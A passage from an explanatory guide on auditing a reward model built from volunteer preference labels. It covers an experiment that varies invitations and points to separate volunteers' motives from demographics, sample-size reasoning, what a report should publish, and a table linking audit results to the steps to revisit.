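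Asking volunteers why they came isn't enough to separate the effect of motive from the effects of age and gender, since young men may be more likely than other people to come for points. The project can't assign motives at random, but it can extend the leaderboard test suggested earlier by varying the invitation as well as the reward. It would show visitors to the same page different invitations, then give everyone who joins the same comparisons and instructions. The last column shows an invented result.

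| Group | Invitation promises points | Volunteers get points | Choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 50% |
| 2 | No | Yes, as a surprise | 55% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 62% |

Groups 1 and 2 answered the same invitation, so the 5-point difference between them shows how getting points changes people's choices. Groups 2 and 3 both get points, so the 7-point difference between them comes from their different invitations, mainly because these attracted different people. Everyone who expects points gets them, so the project never has to break a promise.

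Demographics may explain part of that 7-point difference. Suppose the project reweights group 3 to match group 2's mix of ages, genders and education levels, and the difference falls to 3 points. The recorded traits then account for 4 points, and the other 3 may reflect motives or something the project didn't record, such as experience with chatbots. To test whether a reward model learns the difference, the project would train one model on each group's labels, using the same base model and number of labels for each.

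The experiment needs many volunteers. Suppose each person labels 26 comparisons, and the share in which they choose the longer answer has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across people. With 500 people in each of groups 1 and 2, the experiment would usually detect a difference of 5 points between the groups. If only 100 people in each group were women, it could reliably detect an effect among women only if that effect were about 10 points or more. The project should also count how many people leave each group early.

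### What to publish and when to go back

The team should decide which groups to test, which tests to use and what differences to accept before it trains the final reward model, as it should with its filters. Testing 60 groups at the usual 5% threshold produces about three false alarms on average, even if the model treats every group alike.

The published report should name the base model and state how many people took part, how many labels they gave, and what share of the labels came from the heaviest contributors. It should give each result with a margin of error and the matching result for the comparison model. Readers need the survey questions, the prompt pairs and the examples behind each feature description to check the team's interpretation. The report should also list any groups that were too small to test as untested.

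| Audit result | Where to go back to |
|---|---|
| The model predicts enthusiasts much better than other volunteers | Limits on each person's weight |
| A model trained on one group's labels predicts that group much better than the main model does | Weighting, or separate rewards for groups |
| A group has too few labels to test | Recruitment |
| A leaning appears only after the team filters raters | The filtering rules |
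| The volunteers' and comparison models share a leaning that changes with the base | Choice of base model, or more preference data |
| The reward model favours tailored answers where a demographic detail shouldn't matter | Training data, with more labels on paired prompts |
| Volunteers consistently reward something the project considers harmful | The decision about what a label should count as, then the instructions |
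| The answers never differed on a value the project cares about | The labelling task |

Some of these results have more than one explanation, so the team should change one step at a time and retrain. If a leaning disappears when the team removes a filter, the filter was the cause, and the team has learned this without recruiting new volunteers.

Each repair also makes the audit less independent, because the team starts choosing changes that improve its own test results. The invented project could use 100 of its 200 held-out volunteers while making repairs and reserve the other 100 for the final check. Each half would include only about 20 women, so the project would probably have to recruit more to draw many conclusions about them.
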